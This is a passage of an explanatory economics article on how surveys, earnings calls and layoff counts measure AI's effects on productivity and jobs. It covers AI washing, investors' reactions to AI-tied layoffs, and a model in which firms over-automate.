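The main evidence for this view is *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of American executives by Salomé Baslandze, John Graham, Brent Meyer and five colleagues at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University. On average, the executives estimated that AI raised output per worker at their firms by 1.8% in 2025. Meyer also co-wrote the survey behind the 90% figure. That survey ran in almost the same weeks but found an average American gain of 0.24% over three years.

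### A survey of finance chiefs

Most respondents to the survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke runs every quarter with the two Reserve Banks, according to the paper's *Internet Appendix*. Between 11 November and 8 December 2025, 602 panel members answered, about 24% of the full panel and 45% of those who had taken part in any round since the start of 2024. Over the following weeks, another 132 financial executives answered, whom the team reached through a professional association, the Nasdaq stock exchange and Duke's alumni network. The median firm has 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. About 22% of the firms have at least 500 employees, the survey's threshold for a large firm.

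The March 2026 working paper covers nearly 750 executives and the 27 May revision covers 734, but the main averages did not change. The revision puts more emphasis on how shallow most AI adoption is. A referee has reviewed it, and the Journal of Finance: Insights and Perspectives is due to publish it. *AI, productivity, and work*, a column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, summarised the results for the economics site VoxEU on 27 June. A Federal Reserve research index listed the column on 18 August, which makes it look newer than it is. All three versions use the same executives' answers from the winter of 2025–26.

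In 2025, 59% of the firms spent money on AI, and 85% planned to in 2026. High-skill services such as health care and information led with 66%, followed by finance (59%), low-skill services such as retail (55%), and manufacturing and construction (48%). The sums are small, with the median small firm planning to spend $12,500 in 2026 ($357 per employee) and the median large firm $300,000 ($258 per employee). Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of the spending at small firms and 54% at large ones.

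Among firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% said their workers lacked training and 36% worried about privacy. Only 7% said AI had failed to meet their expectations.

### Reported and implied gains

The 1.8% is the reported gain, the average of executives' direct answers about how AI had changed output per worker. The economists also calculated an implied gain of only 0.6% from the same executives' answers about revenue and headcount.

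Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues explain the calculation in their *Codebook*. They ask executives how much AI changed their firm's revenue over the past 12 months, and how much it changed total employment. Executives answer by choosing a range, and the economists replace each range with its midpoint. An increase of "1 to 5%" becomes 3%, one of "5.1 to 10%" becomes 7.5%, and "little to no change" becomes zero. The economists then subtract the employment figure from the revenue figure. For small changes, this gives roughly the change in revenue per worker. If AI adds 3% to revenue and reduces staff by 3%, revenue per worker rises by about 6%.

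Ten invented firms are enough to reproduce both averages:

| | Reported gain | Revenue | Employment | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | +7.5% | +3% | 0 | +3% |
| Firm B | +7.5% | 0 | −3% | +3% |
| Firm C | +3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven other firms, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | +1.8% | +0.3% | −0.3% | +0.6% |

Firm A produces more and sells some of the extra output. Firm B sells as much as before with fewer people. At firm C, people finish their work faster, but neither sales nor headcount has changed.

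The survey's averages by firm size are these:

| | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, expected for 2026 | Large firms, expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gain in output per worker | +1.67% | +2.10% | +2.97% | +3.06% |
| Effect on revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Effect on employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied gain | about +0.55% | about +1.05% | +1.62% | +2.41% |

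The implied gains for 2025 are the differences between the averages above them. Those for 2026 are the economists' own figures, which differ slightly from what subtraction gives, presumably because some executives answered only one of the two questions. The 2026 figures are almost certainly means, although the May version calls them medians. The median for the whole sample is zero, and weighting the two figures by the number of small and large firms gives 1.8%, which the paper reports as the overall mean.

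For 2026, small and large firms expect the same boost to revenue. The higher implied productivity gain at large firms comes entirely from employing fewer people.

The implied gain in 2025 was highest in finance, at about 0.8%, and was roughly 0.4% in low-skill services and in manufacturing and construction. For 2026, executives' answers imply gains of more than 2% in both finance and high-skill services. These averages include firms that spent nothing on AI. Among firms that invested in AI in 2025, the implied gain in the March version was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

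Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gain is larger than the implied gain mainly because revenue lags, and partly because revenue does not yet reflect better quality. Their best evidence is that in all four sectors, the reported gain for 2025 is about equal to the implied gain for 2026. That pattern would appear if AI made work more efficient in one year and the extra sales followed in the next.

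That is suggestive, but the same people gave both answers in the same sitting. An executive who believes that AI has made staff 3% more productive will expect about 3% more revenue soon, whether or not it comes. The March abstract calls the implied gain "measured", but both figures are executives' estimates, as in the other survey, rather than numbers from company accounts.

The reported gains are plausible. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which AI made customer-support agents and people doing writing assignments more productive. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, productivity has also risen in occupations where AI use has become more common. But faster work on one task doesn't necessarily produce more sales. Optimism, which Baslandze and colleagues list among the limits of their survey, would also explain why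 reported gains exceed implied ones.

### Why the authors credit new products and customers

Output per worker can rise because each worker has more equipment or because firms get more from what they have. Baslandze and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula:

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The weight α is capital's share of income. The paper sets it at 0.3 for finance and high-skill services, 0.4 for manufacturing and construction, and 0.2 for low-skill services. Suppose AI raises a bank's revenue per worker by 2% and its capital per worker by 1%. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 1% = 0.3 percentage points, or 15% of the gain, and the other 1.7 points count as total factor productivity.

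Across the survey, capital's share is also about 15%. During the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and total factor productivity contributed about equally. Accounting explains part of the difference. A company that bought servers in 1998 recorded them as capital, while a company that subscribes to a chatbot records an expense. The data centre appears in the accounts of the technology firm that owns it.

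To find out what accounts for the remaining 85%, the economists asked firms that had invested in AI why they did so. Firms that rated developing or improving products as very or extremely important had implied gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other firms that had invested, and expected 1.2 points more in 2026. The differences were 0.8 and 1.1 points for firms that gave the same rating to reaching or serving customers better. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did not have clearly higher gains. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* similarly reports that firms in the bank's region use AI to expand output with existing staff.

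These results depend on whether one uses reported or implied gains. In the March version, firms that invested to make production more efficient reported gains 1.1 points higher in 2025, but their implied gains were no higher. New customers bring in revenue quickly, so implied gains will tend to favour firms that seek them. The firms that invested in efficiency did expect an implied gain about one point higher in 2026, which fits the idea of a delay.

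The results also change when the economists weight firms by employment, which makes large firms count for more. Firms that set out to cut labour costs then expect implied gains 2.2 points higher in 2026, and firms that used AI to reach customers no longer have an advantage. Since Ma studied listed companies, which tend to be large, the weighted result is more relevant to the layoffs in the Fortune essay. It gives managers of big companies a reason to expect gains from cutting jobs. Firms that invested in AI to develop their workforce's skills, as Ma recommends, had no higher implied gains in 2025 and expected lower ones for 2026 in the weighted results. The economists think such investments may take longer to produce gains.

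### Which jobs grow and which shrink

AI had almost no effect on total employment in 2025, according to these executives. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimate a fall of just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs.

| Sector | Expected effect of AI on employment, 2026 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | −0.51% | −271,000 |
| Finance | −1.20% | −111,000 |
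| Low-skill services | −0.12% | −62,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | −58,000 |

The estimates for low-skill services and for manufacturing and construction are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The range for the total is 78,000 to 925,000 jobs in the March version and 262,000 to 741,000 in the May version, though the estimate itself barely changed. The March range adds up the sectors' margins of error as if every sector's estimate were off in the same direction, while the May range treats the errors as independent.

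Half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their firm, 44% named at least some roles it would replace, and 6% were unsure. Those who named roles expected AI to cut employment by 0.55% in 2026, while those who said it would replace none expected it to increase employment by 0.22%.

Larger changes may come in the mix of jobs. At the average firm, 19% of employees did routine clerical work such as data entry and bookkeeping. Executives expected that share to fall by 0.8 percentage points in 2026 and by 2.2 points by 2028. If total headcount stayed the same, about one clerical job in nine would disappear by 2028. Executives expected the share of skilled technical workers, such as engineers and data analysts, to rise by 0.6 points in 2026 and about 1.4 points by 2028, and creative and managerial jobs to hold steady. Most of the expected clerical losses are at large firms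 and most of the technical gains at small ones, so a clerk who loses a job at a large company would often have to change both employer and occupation to get one of the new technical jobs.

The question about job types did not mention AI, so some of these shifts may have other causes. But firms that invested in AI in 2025 or planned to in 2026 expected their clerical share to fall 3.2 points more by 2028 than firms that did neither, which suggests that AI explains a large part of the shifts.

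For each occupation, the economists also divided the number of times executives described AI as replacing work by the number of times they described it as enhancing work. A ratio above one means executives described replacement more often than enhancement.

| Occupation group | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.03 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 |
| Computing and information technology | 0.60 |
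| Legal | 0.47 |
| Production | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

The ratio shows what executives expect for an occupation but not how many jobs could be affected. The low figure for management may be biased because managers supplied it.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

One survey led to headlines about 90% of executives seeing no gain, while the other reports gains in every sector. The results conflict much less when both are expressed in the same terms.

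| | Survey behind the 90% figure, American firms | Survey of finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Effect of AI on the volume of sales per employee | Effect of AI on output per worker, and separately on revenue and employment |
| Period | Past three years | Past 12 months |
| Weighting | By employment | None for the main averages |
| Firms with a positive effect | At most 9% | Implied gain: 10% to 25% |
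| Average effect so far | +0.24% | Reported +1.8%, implied +0.6% |
| Forecast for productivity | +2.25% over three years | Reported +3.0%, implied +1.8%, for 2026 alone |
| Forecast for employment | −1.2% over three years | −0.4% for 2026 alone |

The biggest difference is that some figures are averages and others are shares of firms. In the appendix to the finance survey, the median gain for 2025 is zero on both measures, so the typical executive in that survey also saw no gain. The implied gain is zero or less for at least three quarters of the firms, so Baslandze and colleagues could accurately have reported that most firms saw no gain from AI.

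The wording of the survey questions also affects the results. An executive at firm C in the example would report a gain in output per worker but none in sales per employee. Between a quarter and a half of the finance executives reported a gain in output per worker, far more than the share with an implied gain. The implied gain is closer to what Yotzov and colleagues asked about, and the surveys differ much less on that measure.

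Still, 0.6% in one year is well above 0.24% in three, even though the gain over three years should be at least as large as the gain in the last of them. Weighting does not explain the difference, because the implied gain is still 0.6% after the economists weight the firms. Baslandze and colleagues leave out executives who were unsure, but counting every missing answer as zero would lower the implied average only to about 0.55%.

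The samples may explain more of the gap. Executives who find AI useful may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it, and in this one investors rated a list of AI's possible benefits before reporting what it had achieved. Yotzov and colleagues also count every gain above 5% as 7.5%, while the finance survey has a separate category for gains above 10%. None of these differences is obviously large enough to account for the gap, part of which remains unexplained.

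The employment forecasts are about 0.4% a year in both surveys. In March, Baslandze and colleagues wrote that the other survey's findings "generally corroborate" their own. That is fair for employment and for the small size of past effects, but less so for productivity forecasts.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

A productivity paradox arises when a technology is in wide use but no matching gain appears in productivity figures. Solow's 1987 remark about computers is the classic statement. The gains from computers appeared in the figures in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Electricity took several decades to raise productivity, because firms first had to reorganise factories and retrain workers.

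In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation for such delays. Firms need new procedures, skills and data to benefit from a technology like electricity or computing. Building these takes work, but the statistics mostly do not count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore follows a J shape, stalling or dipping while firms build these assets and rising once they use them.

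Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $20 million a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI, and the other 95 sell $19 million. Sales per worker fall by 5%, which understates the firm's progress because the five have made something valuable. The next year all 100 do their usual work, and the new procedures lift sales to $21.6 million. Sales per worker are now 8% above where they started. They are nearly 14% above the low point, but that overstates the second year's progress because part of the rise comes from the five returning to their usual work.

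Baslandze and colleagues cite the J-curve hypothesis to explain why reported gains exceed implied ones. They suggest that firms still spend much of their time with AI experimenting and learning. That is plausible, but they did not ask how much staff time goes into such work, which is the main information needed to test the explanation. Their averages also show no dip, since the implied gain was already slightly positive in 2025, so the survey supports a delay more than a J-curve.

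Real gains can also stay out of revenue for a reason other than delay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, quotes the economist Serdar Ozkan's argument that AI makes some products so abundant that they lose value. If every advertising agency can produce twice as many animations, competition may halve the price, so customers benefit but revenue per worker doesn't rise. National statistics adjust for falling prices, so they should still capture the gain if statisticians measure prices well, but a company's sales would not show it.

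### What companies tell investors

Ozkan and two colleagues studied what managers say about the timing of AI's gains. For the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*, published on 31 July 2026, they searched about 490,000 earnings-call transcripts from 5,198 listed American firms between 2000 and 2025. They extracted every sentence with words such as "productive" or "efficiency". A language model then discarded irrelevant sentences, leaving about 911,000, and labelled the rest by whether they involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

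By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of managers' sentences about productivity also mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with about three quarters of the other productivity sentences. If the 95% share held in late 2025, fewer than 1 in 100 productivity sentences described a past or current gain from AI.

This makes it hard to accuse companies of claiming large gains that the figures don't show, since most promise gains and few say they have already achieved them. Nearly all the AI sentences (95%) describe productivity as increasing, which matches the optimism that Ma found.

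By 2025, investment was growing faster at firms that spoke positively about AI than at other listed firms. But the largest technology companies, which are building AI infrastructure, account for much of that faster growth, and their spending is weak evidence of what an insurer or a retailer will gain from AI.

### When a delay becomes an excuse

The argument that AI's gains are delayed fits any result, because if productivity does not rise, its supporters can still say that AI will pay off later. Comparisons with electricity and computers do not solve this, because people choose those examples knowing that both succeeded. A technology that would eventually disappoint would also show no gains in its early years.

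How serious this is depends on the length of the delay. Aakash Kalyani, another of the St. Louis economists, told Lichtenberg that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread and that nobody knows in advance what signal would show that AI's gains had arrived. Kalyani may well be right, but a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before the 2040s is of little use to a manager deciding on layoffs this year. Baslandze and colleagues' figures suggest a lag of about one year, which makes their version of the argument much easier to test.

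If revenue lags by one year, a repeat of the survey for 2026 should show an implied gain of about 1.8%. If the implied gain is 0.6% again, and executives still report 3% and expect the revenue next year, that would be strong evidence against a one-year lag. A recession could also hold revenue down, but the survey question covers only AI's effect, so executives should in principle allow for that.

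If AI's gains take time to appear, firms that adopted it in 2023 should by now have larger implied gains than similar firms that adopted it in 2025. If they don't, delay is a poor explanation.

The earnings calls provide a weak test of this argument, and the result is mildly unfavourable. As some of the gains that managers promised in 2023 arrived, the share of AI sentences about the future should have fallen, but the St. Louis Fed economists found the same pattern in 2023 and 2025. More firms may have started to talk about AI by 2025, and better tools may have led managers to expect new gains, so new promises could have kept the share from falling even as earlier ones were fulfilled. Following the same firms over time would show whether that happened.

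Expectations that keep rising without results would be another bad sign. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their forecast of AI's effect on productivity over the next three years from 1.5% to 1.9%. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year, so they can compare such forecasts with what the same executives later report.

### Whether delay leaves room for morale

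The finance survey has no questions about morale, so it cannot rule out Ma's explanation, but its results by firm size are some evidence against that explanation. In 2025 the reported gain exceeded the implied gain by about 1.1 percentage points at both small and large firms. Large firms planned to cut jobs because of AI, while small firms expected to add a few. If fear of layoffs were keeping AI's gains out of revenue, the gap between reported and implied gains should have been wider at large firms. This evidence is limited because most of the planned cuts had not yet happened. Frightened workers might also reduce the reported gain as much as the implied one, leaving the gap unchanged.

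Low morale could also contribute to the delay. Redesigning work around AI requires help from the people who do the work. If AI-tied layoffs lead them to keep time-saving ideas to themselves, the redesign will take longer and the gains will arrive later. One could test this by comparing firms that announced AI-tied layoffs with firms in the same industry that adopted AI at the same time but announced no such layoffs. If Ma is right, revenue per worker should rise later at the firms with layoffs, after adjusting for the immediate effect of having fewer workers.

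## Why companies cut jobs in the name of AI, and how investors respond

Some companies have cut jobs in the name of AI before most firms could show a benefit from it. Their managers have a coherent case for doing so, but sceptics say that many of the cuts had other causes and that AI is just the most flattering explanation.

### The managers' case

The most direct reason is that AI lets fewer people do the same work. In February 2026 Block, a financial technology company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The paper also cites Salesforce, a business-software company that replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their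 own. Salesforce's claim is easier to assess because it concerns one kind of work, while Dorsey's covers almost half a company and outsiders can't tell how many of those jobs AI was doing.

A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) describes an employee at the technology company Oracle who learned by email that hers was one of 21,000 jobs Oracle had cut during the year because it was investing more in AI. This differs from Dorsey's claim, because a company can dismiss people to pay for data centres even if no software is ready to do their work. The employee, whom the newspaper calls Lindsay, believed that Oracle was cutting jobs to fund AI and had also been "using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us". She is now in a legal dispute with the company.

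The need to pay for AI explains job cuts at a company like Oracle much better than cuts at an ordinary company. In the survey of finance chiefs, the median large firm planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, less than three employees would cost at $120,000 a year each. Few companies outside the technology industry would need a mass layoff to afford that.

Managers can also argue that cutting jobs early makes an organisation adopt the tools. Suppose AI could save a team of ten people a fifth of their time. If all ten stay, the spare hours may go to longer meetings, and the team doesn't have to change how it works. If the manager budgets for eight people, the team has to use AI to save that time. But if the manager has overestimated and AI saves only a tenth, eight people are left with work for nine and have less time than before to learn the new tools.

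### The rival account: AI washing

AI washing means attributing to AI a layoff that would have happened anyway. A company that hired 400 people too many during the pandemic could tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is ahead of its competitors in using AI, rather than admit that it misjudged demand. The *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. In it, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thinks this is why companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

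Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known person to have made the accusation. According to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a study of how posts about AI layoffs spread on X, Altman acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman knows many technology executives, but he also has an interest in AI not being blamed for unemployment.

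The study also cites the survey finding that most companies see no productivity gain from AI. If AI has not made a company's workers more productive, it is unlikely to have made them unnecessary. However, the companies announcing large layoffs tied to AI may be among the exceptions.

The timing of the job losses is better evidence. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs steadily outside recessions, but lost jobs overall in the three years to February 2026. The decline began long before advances in AI threatened jobs more widely, so something else was already shrinking office employment and may still be doing so at companies that now blame AI.

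None of this shows which layoffs are AI washing, and a single round of layoffs can be partly due to AI and partly not. If a company would have cut 200 jobs anyway and AI allowed it to cut 100 more, AI accounts for only a third of the 300 cuts it announces as "because of AI". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that AI projects should start from a specific business problem. The article suggests that a plan looks much like plain cost cutting if it doesn't specify which work will be redesigned. Salesforce's cuts pass that test. A stronger test would be to check a year later whether the company had hired other people, perhaps in another country, to do the same work.

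Ma's argument still applies to AI washing, when a company falsely blames AI for job cuts, provided workers believe the claim. Unlike a company whose software really has replaced people, such a company could avoid much of the damage to morale by giving the real reason.

But AI washing could also explain the missing gains more simply. If a company cut jobs because its sales were weak, and had barely begun to use AI, then AI had produced little productivity gain for frightened workers to cancel out.

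### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Each month, Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Its November report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) counts 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Employers attributed 142,393 of these to AI, according to a summary of the report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began tracking it as a separate reason.

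The monthly AI figure for April comes from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, and the figure for May comes from CME Group (2026). Other monthly figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' June report, *Challenger Report* (2026), and the firm's July and November reports. Subtracting these monthly figures from the running totals gives the figures for the remaining months.

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
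|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 27,645 | 217,362 | 13% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August–October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The share of job cuts attributed to AI varies too much from month to month to reflect changes in what AI can do. AI accounted for only about 3% of October's cuts, compared with 33% in July, and the number of cuts attributed to it in November was more than 16 times October's. A few large announcements probably drive the monthly figures.

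In November, for example, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld reports that consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012, and that Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. If the firm that compiles the layoff figures classed the plan under AI, Procter & Gamble could account for most of November's AI figure. The firm counts all of a multi-year reduction when the employer announces it, so many of these jobs will exist for years. CME Group also warns that the series does not separate imminent layoffs from distant ones.

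Still, the November figures show AI-tied cuts spreading beyond the technology industry. In *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), an article from The Hill reprinted by Inland News Today, Andy Challenger says consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI in long-term plans for how they work. Allstate, one of these insurers, is cutting staff as part of an AI efficiency programme.

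The counts are based on what employers say, and the firm has to decide how to classify vague statements. It classified a 7% reduction at the payments company Visa as AI-related because Visa attributed it to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. But it did not count 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in New York. The nurses' union said Montefiore was replacing the nurses with AI software, which the hospital called misleading. Montefiore had a reason to avoid naming AI, because replacing nurses with AI would oblige it under the union contract to meet with union leaders. The counts may therefore miss some cuts that AI caused and include some that it didn't.

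Part of the rise in layoffs tied to AI may be a change in wording. A separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", covers cuts where the employer cites new technology and only alludes to AI. It had 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026, all at Montefiore. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, and the 2026 figure is already about 2.6 times as high. If every "possibly AI" cut in 2025 had also counted as AI, the 2026 figure would be only 1.9 times as high.

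Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the first eleven months of 2025, largely because the federal government had made huge cuts that year. Without government jobs, the total still fell by more than a fifth, while AI-tied cuts rose by almost 88,000. The counts can't distinguish between employers relabelling some ordinary layoffs as AI cuts and AI replacing more people in a year when other causes of layoffs receded. Magrini told Human Resources Director that Lightcast does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data.

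### Jobs that companies never filled

Layoffs may be the smaller part of the decline in white-collar jobs. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to people companies never hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Axios, which covered the report in *1m+ missing jobs*, reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

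By comparison, the job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 total about one seventh of 1.5 million, even if all of them were white-collar jobs that have already been eliminated.

The size of the gap depends on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, argues for comparing employment with what it would have been if generative AI had never arrived, rather than asking whether it is rising or falling. Suppose a group of industries has 30 million jobs and adds none for three years. If employment would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, about 1.4 million jobs are missing. If it would have grown by 1% a year, only 0.9 million are. Nobody can observe the right growth rate, and the figure in Levanon's title is twice the November report's.

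The finding is hard to explain if companies are only correcting their over-hiring in 2021 and 2022. Undoing that hiring would return employment to its old trend. For employment to fall 1.5 million below the trend, companies must have cut far too much or come to need fewer office workers for some other reason. AI could be that reason, but the decline began in 2023, when most companies had barely started using it.

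This also limits how much of the change Ma's explanation can cover, because a company that doesn't replace people who leave has no layoff to announce, and its staff haven't seen anyone lose a job to AI. They may notice the empty desks, and younger workers may worry about finding their next job, but they wouldn't get the sudden shock that Ma found after layoff announcements. Managers who want a smaller workforce without that shock could leave jobs unfilled, which is how the British firms expect to make most of their reductions, though this is slower and gives managers less control over who goes.

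### How an event study works

Investors react quickly to a layoff by buying or selling the company's shares. Economists measure this reaction with an event study, which separates the effect of the announcement from the movement of the market. They use earlier prices to estimate how strongly the share normally follows the market, then calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's price change around the event minus the change expected from the market's movement.

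Suppose a company's shares normally move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. The company announces a layoff, and a researcher examines its shares over the three days around the announcement, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to respond.

| | Market | Expected change in the share | Actual change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
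| Day of the announcement | +1.0% | +1.2% | +3.0% | +1.8% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| Total | | | | +1.2% |

Other company news, such as quarterly results published the same day, could also have caused that 1.2%. Researchers therefore average over many announcements, so unrelated good and bad news roughly cancels out.

Ma reports that the average return after AI-tied layoff announcements was close to zero. For more than half of the announcements, the reaction was negative or close to zero. Block was an exception; its share price jumped. Ma says his team's earlier research similarly found that announcements of AI investment did not consistently raise share prices.

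The essay does not give the average or the number of layoffs behind it. If abnormal returns typically vary by five percentage points between companies, an average over 100 announcements has a margin of error of about one point either way, or $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. The true average could therefore be a moderate gain or loss even if the result is "close to zero".

The "more than half" figure is even less informative, because it combines negative reactions with neutral ones. If, out of 100 companies, 30 saw their share price fall by 2%, 25 saw no change and 45 saw a 2% rise, the reaction would be negative or close to zero in 55 cases, but the average would be a gain of 0.3%.

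### What a flat share price reveals

Ma interprets investors' muted response as a sign that the layoffs do significant hidden harm, mainly by making employees afraid. The reasoning is that cutting jobs saves money, so if the share price doesn't rise, investors must expect something to cancel the savings.

Suppose the company worth $10 billion cuts 1,000 jobs and saves $100 million a year after tax. If investors expect the savings to last and value them at ten times the yearly amount, the company should be worth $1 billion more, and its shares should rise by 10%. If the shares don't move, damage to morale could explain the missing $1 billion, but so could several other things.

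Investors may have expected the layoff. If they already thought it 80% likely, the share price would include $800 million of the $1 billion in savings before the announcement. The remaining $200 million would raise the price by less than 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

Investors may also take the layoff as a sign that business is worse than they thought, since companies cut jobs when they expect to sell less. If investors lower their sales forecasts enough to take $1 billion off the company's value, the two effects cancel out. This would be especially likely if the company is AI washing and investors see through it.

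Job cuts also have obvious costs, such as severance pay. If competitors can make the same cuts, competition may force all the companies to lower their prices, and customers would then get much of the benefit.

Ma's interpretation, that the share price reflects damage to morale, also requires investors to foresee harm that the company's managers have overlooked. Investors might do so if they had watched earlier layoffs go badly, but the other explanations don't require them to understand the workforce better than its managers do.

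Surprise could explain Block's jump, since few investors can have expected the company to cut nearly half its jobs at once. Investors may also have believed Dorsey about AI, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds also rose, by about 600%, after it announced a move into AI, according to CBS News. Managers who remember striking cases like these may expect investors to reward any mention of AI, and Ma's average is a useful correction.

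Citing AI could still help a company whose share price doesn't rise. If a layoff blamed on weak sales would have lowered the price by 3%, and the same layoff blamed on AI leaves it unchanged, the AI explanation was worth 3% to shareholders. Comparing AI-tied layoffs with other layoffs would test this, and would also help to test Ma's result on sentiment. Ma's team could also check whether analysts lowered their sales forecasts after the announcements. If they didn't, and the news came as a surprise, hidden costs would become a much more plausible explanation.

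### When each firm gains and all of them lose

Layoffs can also do harm beyond the company making them. In an economic model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm profits from cutting jobs, but the cuts reduce what workers can spend and therefore every firm's sales.

In the model, identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. Dismissed workers recover only part of their lost income, and they would have spent some of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales. The firms share that loss equally. With ten firms, the one that dismisses a worker gets the whole saving and bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

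In symbols, *s* is the saving per automated job, ℓ is the spending that the industry loses per dismissed worker, *N* is the number of firms and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. When the answers fall between zero and all of the jobs:

share that each firm automates = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

share that would be best for all firms together = (*s* − ℓ) / *k*

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half of their income in the industry, and dismissed workers who recover 30% of what they lose. If the wage is $100,000, then *s* is $70,000 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000. With ten firms and *k* set at $100,000, each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs, although 35% would be best for all of them together. The formulas give these changes in yearly profit, compared with no automation:

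| | Profit per original job at firm A | Profit per original job at each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten firms automate 35% | +$6,100 | +$6,100 |
| Firm A automates 66.5%, the others 35% | +$11,100 | +$5,000 |
| All ten firms automate 66.5% | +$1,200 | +$1,200 |

Each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do, so they all end up in the bottom row. Foreseeing this does not help, because a firm that held back alone would lose the savings and still suffer most of the fall in sales. An agreement to hold back would not last either, since every firm would profit from breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the policies they examine, only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. In this example the tax would be $31,500 per automated job, the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms.

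The result depends heavily on what happens to the dismissed workers. If they quickly find jobs that pay as well, ℓ is zero and the problem disappears. The basic model also assumes that AI lowers costs without increasing output and that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but the problem remains when the paper relaxes both assumptions. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. With US unemployment at 4.1% in October 2026, there is little sign yet that layoffs tied to AI have reduced spending across the economy.

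Ma's argument and this model both describe layoffs that defeat their purpose, but they differ on where the harm falls. In Ma's account, layoffs hurt the company itself because frightened employees use AI poorly. A manager who understood this would stop for the company's own sake. In the model, the remaining workers are as productive as ever, and a manager who understands the consequences still makes the cuts because competitors share the resulting loss of sales. A company with no competitors would avoid this problem because it would bear the whole loss, but it could still frighten its staff.

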